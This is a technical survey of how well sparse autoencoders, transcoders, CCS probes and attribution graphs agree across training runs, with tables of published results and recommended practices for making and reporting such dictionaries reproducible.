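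Whether CCS converges depends strongly on the dataset. On snli, one seed gives a good probe and another gives a probe that does no better than guessing.

The last column comes from a method that needs no restarts. After centring the activations, Schouten and Bloem look for the unit vector v that makes the sum of (v·x⁺)(v·x⁻) over all pairs as negative as possible. This happens when the two texts in each pair have large scores of opposite sign. The solution is an eigenvector of a matrix, which standard linear algebra routines compute without a starting point, although its sign is arbitrary.

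The eigenvalues also help explain why restarts disagree. If the first eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, the pairs differ consistently in only one way. On the datasets where CCS was unreliable, the eigenvalues were closer together, which indicates several competing directions. On copa, the first direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS probe.

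The copa result also shows that a reproducible solution can be wrong. The closed-form method would return the sentiment direction every time, although the aim was to find truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) likewise notes that the most prominent feature left after normalisation may not be the model's knowledge.

### Why both directions of a transcoder latent must match

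A transcoder latent reads an MLP's input but writes to its output, so knowing its encoder or decoder direction tells you little about the other. Two latents may both write a direction that makes "Paris" more likely, while one responds to "the capital of France" and the other to "the Eiffel Tower". Matching latents across runs by decoder alone would treat these two as the same, and matching by encoder alone would confuse latents that respond to the same text but have different effects.

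An active latent with encoder direction e and decoder direction d adds the matrix deᵀ to the linear map from the layer's input to its output. The cosine similarity between two such matrices is the product of the encoder cosine and the decoder cosine. If two latents barely pass a threshold of 0.7 on both cosines, their matrices therefore have a similarity of only 0.49.

A brief literature search found only one study that compares transcoders trained from different seeds. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders with 64 active latents and different starting weights on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder cosine similarities with some latent in the other run were both above 0.7.

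| Latents | Shared latents | Share of the dictionary | Share of all activations | Shared latents that match an MLP neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 9,800 | 30% | 30% | 78% |
| 65,536 | 13,000 | 20% | 25% | 74% |
| 131,072 | 16,500 | 13% | 22% | 67% |
| 262,144 | 20,400 | 8% | 20% | 62% |
| 1,048,576 | 22,000 | 2% | 14% | 48% |

Making the dictionary 32 times larger only about doubled the number of shared latents. In the largest dictionary, 86% of activations came from latents with no counterpart in the other run. If both runs approximate the layer about equally well, as runs of the same design usually do, they do so mostly with different latents.

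Latents that closely match a single neuron are the main exception. At the smallest width, 94% of them reappeared, compared with about 9% of the rest. This makes sense because the MLP's neurons are the same for every run.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained two SAEs on the output of the same MLP, with 262,144 latents and 64 active at a time. The SAEs shared only 4.8% of their latents, compared with 8% for the transcoders. So transcoders are not necessarily less reproducible than SAEs, although each figure comes from a single pair of runs.

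JumpReLU transcoders of this width had 67,000 shared latents, compared with 28,000 for TopK transcoders trained with the same code. Dead latents may explain this difference, although it seems to agree with the SAE results of Gerasimov and colleagues, in which JumpReLU was more stable. About 202,000 JumpReLU latents and 83,000 TopK latents were active on a test sample. If all the shared latents were active, they made up almost the same share of the active latents, at 33% for JumpReLU and 34% for TopK.

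The transcoders may also be undertrained. The main TopK runs lasted 15,000 steps, or about 490 million tokens. At the end, the encoder directions of latents that did not match a neuron still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values. Training several times as long would show whether the low agreement persists.

Initializing the encoder from the MLP's neurons would make a comparison between runs less informative, because two runs would have nearly matching encoders before training begins. The layer has 20,480 neuron directions, counting positive and negative activations separately, so a run with 262,144 latents starts with about 13 copies of each. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried this initialization and found that training converged faster, and that 92% of encoder directions ended up with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, up from 11%.

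### Skip connections

Some transcoders have a skip connection, a matrix S that carries the input straight to the output:

TC(x) = Dz + d + Sx

The skip matrix S can compute part of what the latents would otherwise compute. For any number a, ReLU(a) = a + ReLU(−a), so a latent with encoder direction e and decoder direction v has exactly the same effect as a skip term veᵀ plus a latent with encoder direction −e and decoder direction v. Two runs could compute the same function in these two ways, but their latents would have opposite encoder directions and would never be active on the same input.

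If e·x is positive as often as it is negative, both versions are equally sparse on average. For a rare feature, the sparsity rule should favour the version that is active less often. Ties are therefore most likely for latents that are active about half the time. The skip connection can fully absorb a latent that is active on every input, together with its bias.

Comparing latents alone can therefore exaggerate the disagreement between runs. Another option is to compare the whole local linear map, S plus the sum of deᵀ over all active latents, on the same inputs. This requires no matching of latents, and it accounts for cases where the latents in one run do what the skip connection does in another. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared similar maps from transcoders without skip connections to those of the original MLP and found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, so agreement between runs would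 not show that either run is faithful to the MLP.

### Circuit graphs and cross-layer transcoders

The nodes of an attribution graph are latents, so an edge can reappear in another run only if the latents at both ends do. If 60% of the nodes in each layer had a counterpart in the other run and the matches were independent, 36% of the edges between two layers could be compared, and about 8% of the paths through five layers. The real figures depend on which latents enter the graph. For nearly every transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested, latents that match a neuron made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers. Graphs may therefore be more reproducible in those layers than the dictionaries as a whole.

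The search found no study that retrained transcoders and compared the resulting graphs. The closest evidence comes from SAEs. When they were retrained with different starting weights or data orders, the graph from one run poorly predicted the graph from another.

Graphs vary even when the dictionary stays fixed. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds circuits from SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B by contrasting two sets of example texts. It drew these sets twice and compared the resulting circuits. The Jaccard overlap, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either, was 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy. The steering vectors, which average over the latents in each circuit, were more similar for sycophancy (cosine similarity 0.97) than for toxicity (0.90), even though the sycophancy circuits overlapped less. Measuring the effect of retraining alone therefore requires using the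 same prompts, example texts and pruning settings in every run.

Runs of a cross-layer transcoder can differ in additional ways because its latents also write to later layers. One run can use a latent in layer 3 to write directly to layer 10, while another uses a chain of latents in between. Their outputs could be the same, but the first run's graph would have one edge where the second's has several. A latent in the first of 26 layers also has 26 decoder directions, and two latents that match in one of them may still differ in the others.

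I found no seed comparison of cross-layer transcoders either. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in two published cross-layer transcoders, latents that relied more on writing to later layers resembled individual neurons less, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. In per-layer transcoders, the latents that did not resemble neurons were the least reproducible. If the same holds for cross-layer transcoders, the long-range connections that distinguish them would be the least reproducible part of their graphs, but nobody seems to have tested this.

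## What to do when runs disagree

Disagreement between runs matters only if it affects the conclusion. Someone who only needs good reconstructions can accept latents that change with the seed, as long as the reconstructions agree within the tolerance. If the conclusion depends on individual latents, the remedies range from longer training to a different training method.

### Train longer while agreement is rising

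Longer training helps only if agreement is still rising as the training budget grows. The latest increase gives a rough idea of how much is left to gain. Suppose doubling the number of tokens raised agreement from 0.70 to 0.74, and each further doubling adds half as much as the one before. All further doublings together would then add only 0.04. The first three would add 0.035 of that and make each run eight times as long.

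Once agreement levels off, as the share of unstable latents did on GPT-2, additional runs are a better use of compute, and most of the other remedies require them anyway.

### Report only what reappears

A researcher can also keep the whole SAE for reconstruction but interpret only the latents that reappear in other runs.

Keeping only the stable latents leaves a large part of the SAE's activity without an interpretation. The figures that Gerasimov and colleagues give for GPT-2 imply that, of the 64 latents active on a typical token, about 38 were stable, 3 were unstable and 23 reappeared in only some of the runs, so about 40% of the active latents would be left out. However, the stable latents are easier to describe. The share whose automatic description perfectly predicted their activity was about 4.5 times larger among stable latents than among unstable ones.

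Filtering may also remove a few latents with large effects, since Delisle and Tan found that the most important latents were often the least reproducible. Switching off all the excluded latents together shows their combined effect.

If the excluded latents span much the same subspace in every run, it makes sense to report the subspace. For example, a researcher could claim that a certain 20-dimensional subspace carries information about spelling, rather than that one latent represents words beginning with "Tro", and test this by removing all 20 dimensions at once. Such a claim is informative only if the subspace is small. The subspace spanned by all the unstable latents in GPT-2 is too large to support a specific claim.

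### Stacking chains that do not mix

Bayesian statisticians can combine chains that have settled on different peaks. Simply pooling the draws gives each peak a weight that depends on how many chains happened to end up there. Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020), in *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*, choose the weights by predictive accuracy instead:

1. Run many chains from widely scattered starting points.
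2. Compute split R-hat separately for each chain, to check that it has settled within its own region.
3. If there are many chains, group those that agree with one another.
4. For each data point yᵢ, estimate the probability density pₖ(yᵢ) that chain k would predict without having seen that point.
5. Find the weights wₖ that maximise the score below. They can't be negative and must add up to 1.
6. Add more chains until the score stops improving.

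score = Σᵢ log(w₁p₁(yᵢ) + … + w_K p_K(yᵢ))

Suppose one chain gives half of the data points a density of 0.3 and the other half 0.003, and a second chain does the reverse. Each chain alone has an average log density of −3.5. Averaging the two densities with equal weights gives every point a density of about 0.15, which raises the average log density to −1.9. The calculation reuses the existing draws, so it takes far less time than the sampling.

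The stacked result is generally not the posterior distribution. In one example by Yao and colleagues, the data cluster around 10 and −10, but the model allows only one centre. The exact posterior puts almost all its probability near 9.8, so it describes only half of the data. Stacking gives that peak a weight of 0.52 and predicts the data much better. Stacking therefore suits people who want good predictions from an imperfect model more than those who want the exact posterior. It also can't include a peak that no chain has found.

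### Ensembles of SAEs

The closest SAE counterpart, naive bagging, averages the reconstructions of several runs. Unlike stacking, it gives every run the same weight. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) shows that the average over J SAEs equals the output of one large SAE that contains all J dictionaries, with every activation divided by J. In the paper's other method, boosting, each new SAE learns to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed, and the ensemble adds up the reconstructions.

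One study compared ensembles of eight SAEs with a single SAE that had as many latents as the whole ensemble. It measured stability as the average cosine similarity between each latent and its best match in four repetitions of the same procedure.

| Language model | Measure | Single large SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Explained variance | 0.987 | 0.929 | 0.998 |
| Pythia-160M | Stability | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
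| Gemma 2 2B | Explained variance | 0.948 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Stability | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

The stability scores for bagging are hard to compare with those for the single large SAE. Bagging doesn't change the latents each run learned, so it can't make any of them more reproducible. But each bagged latent can match a latent in any of 32 other SAEs (four ensembles of eight), while a latent in the single large SAE can match one in only four others.

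Bagging also keeps near-copies of the same latent from different runs, which matters when someone wants to remove a concept by switching off a fixed number of latents. Gadgil and colleagues switched off the 20 latents most related to gender, to stop a classifier from using gender to tell professors from nurses. Bagging scored 0.021, the single large SAE 0.047 and boosting 0.066. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that bagging scored lowest because similar latents remained active. The test is a version of SCR, which Chanin found unreliable, but the explanation is plausible. Ensembles also take several times as much compute as one of their members, and boosting can't train its SAEs in parallel.

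### A pooled dictionary without duplicates

Gerasimov and colleagues avoid the duplicates and keep the SAE at its original size. They go through the latents of all runs and add a latent to a pool only if its cosine similarity with every latent already there is below 0.7. They then estimate how often each pooled latent reappears across the runs, initialize a new SAE with the 16,384 most frequent, and train it for about 2 million more tokens.

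The pooled SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and held up on standard benchmarks. SAEs built from the least reproducible latents did worse than even a randomly initialised SAE trained for the same 2 million tokens. The last column of the table repeats Chanin's noise thresholds, which come from a different SAE, so they are only a rough guide.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Pooled SAE | Smallest reliable difference |
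|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.656 | 0.673 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.818 | 0.850 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.269 | 0.258 | 0.031 (10 latents) |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.107 | 0.090 | 0.083 (50 latents) |

Only the improvement in automated interpretation is clearly larger than the noise.

Pooling is a good choice when several runs already exist, and a modest number of them is enough. But the additional training made some of the selected latents less reproducible again, so their reappearance rates should be measured after it. A stricter check is to split the runs into two halves, build a pooled SAE from each and compare the two, so that their agreement can't come from shared source runs.

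### Penalise the weights

If results from the original training method vary too much between runs, the remaining option is to change the method. The simplest change is to switch the sparsity rule, for example from TopK to JumpReLU, which was more stable on GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried giving more weight to reconstruction errors in directions where the activations vary little. This reduced instability but made reconstruction much worse.

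Another small change is to add a squared-weight penalty to the loss. Jedryszek and Crook tested this with TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. The decoder directions had a fixed length, so the penalty acted only on the encoder. Across three seeds, the share of live latents whose encoder and decoder both matched rose from under 2% to about 35%.

The penalty takes almost no extra compute, but it killed about 90% of the latents. With 40 active latents per token, 1,699 of 16,384 survived. The number of shared latents therefore grew much less than the percentage did, from fewer than 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly selects a suitable dictionary size. Training an unpenalised SAE with about 1,700 latents would test this, but they left it to future work.

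They also report that steering with a latent succeeded in 13.0% of attempts with the penalty and 6.3% without it. These figures include only latents with a valid automatic description. All 300 sampled latents had one without the penalty, but only 185 of 300 did with it. If every attempt with the other 115 had failed, the success rate with the penalty would be 8%.

### Archetypal SAEs

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel et al., 2025) describes a relaxed version of its method that lets each decoder direction move slightly away from a weighted average of cluster centres. The paper reports that this version reconstructs activations about as well as a TopK SAE and remains very stable.

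Their experiments used vision models, and other groups have had trouble repeating this success. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction on text activations. Choi and colleagues left archetypal SAEs out of their comparison because they found no settings stable enough on either vision or language models. Archetypal SAEs are therefore hard to recommend for language models for now.

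### Identifiable SAEs

Even two runs with identical dictionaries can activate different latents. Suppose both dictionaries contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and two latents may be active at once. One encoder can reconstruct (1, 1) with the first two directions, and another can use only the third. Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries allow this kind of ambiguity for any encoder, and they designed the identifiable SAE (iSAE) to reduce it. They make three changes to a TopK SAE:

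- Activations can be negative, so one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite.
- A penalty pushes latents that tend to be active together towards being perpendicular.
- In one version, the encoder refines its activations in five steps instead of computing them once.

The table shows results on Pythia-160M. Latent overlap is the number of matched latents active in both runs on the same input, divided by the number active in either.

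| SAE | Reconstruction error | Matched decoder cosine | Latent overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Signed activations only | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With the penalty | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With the penalty and five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

Most of the improvement in agreement came from allowing negative activations, which raised the reconstruction error by 7%. The five-step encoder gave the best reconstruction, but its runs agreed slightly less than TopK runs on both measures. That encoder was almost perfectly reproducible on synthetic data, but this did not carry over to a language model.

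Choi and colleagues tested iSAEs on four vision and language models and found less benefit. Decoder agreement averaged 0.77, compared with 0.73 for TopK, but the activations of matched latents correlated at only 0.43 on average, compared with 0.69 for TopK. The treatment of signs may explain part of this gap, because matched latents that point in opposite directions have negatively correlated activations until one of them is flipped.

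### Per-sample sparse coding

An ordinary encoder computes the activations in one pass, and they are often not the best ones for the dictionary. Choi and colleagues showed this on synthetic data. They kept a trained ReLU SAE's dictionary fixed and optimised the activations separately for each input, which raised the correlation with the true activations from 0.83 to 0.98.

Their method, ConSDL, does this throughout training and has no encoder. For every input x, it looks for the non-negative activations z that minimise

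½‖x − Dz − d‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where D is the dictionary and d is the decoder bias. It takes 30 optimisation steps, then adjusts the sizes of the selected activations without the sparsity penalty, because that penalty makes them too small. Only then does it update the dictionary. A further penalty keeps latents that are active together from becoming near-duplicates.

Averaged over the four models, ConSDL had a decoder agreement of 0.84 and a correlation of 0.78 between matched activations. These scores were 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the averages of six existing types of SAE, but some of those types did poorly. ConSDL's scores were 1.9% and 13.3% higher than those of the best existing type on each measure. On Pythia-160M, ConSDL was about level with the best existing type on both measures.

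With 12,288 latents on Pythia-160M, ConSDL took about 10 times as long per token to train as TopK and 22 times as long to compute activations. These figures exclude the time needed to run the language model. Training on 500 million tokens would take about 87 minutes instead of 9 on one H100. That is manageable, but Choi and colleagues did not test models with billions of parameters. For the same compute, one could instead train ten TopK SAEs and pool their reproducible latents. ConSDL makes most sense when the activations of individual latents need to agree across runs, since its advantage is largest there.

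### Agreement by construction

Runs can agree because the method ties them all to the same starting point. Brzozowski and Chung raise this objection to archetypal SAEs, whose runs share cluster centres.

Directions close to the average of the data look stable across runs whatever happens during training. For example, suppose every direction is the sum of one common vector of length 1 and an unrelated perpendicular part of length 0.5. Any two latents then have a cosine similarity of about 1/1.25 = 0.8. Comparing randomly paired latents reveals this problem, because their similarity would otherwise be near zero.

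Researchers can test whether training brings the runs together by giving each run its own anchor, either a random start or cluster centres from a separate sample of activations. They can measure agreement before training and at several points during it. The method passes if agreement starts near the random baseline and rises above that of ordinary SAEs with similar reconstruction error. Archetypal SAEs with random starts did not pass this test on Pythia-160M.

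A shared anchor can still be useful, for instance to give latents the same numbering in several SAEs, but the resulting agreement is not evidence that the data determine the directions. Getting the same dictionary with centres from separate samples would be much better evidence.

### What to report

To fix their criteria in advance, Patil and colleagues wrote their predictions, thresholds and scoring rules into their analysis code, and stored a timestamped record of it before training the networks for their final tests. Anyone who publishes an SAE or transcoder should report:

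- the number of runs, including failed ones, and what differed between them
- anything the runs shared, such as starting weights, cluster centres or source SAEs
- the loss and sparsity of each run, and agreement at two or more training lengths
- the matching rule and threshold, and agreement in both directions and activations
- the random baseline for each agreement score, and a standard error that allows for overlapping pairs
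- the share of latents that are neither dead nor near-duplicates
- the reappearance rate of every latent, published with the weights
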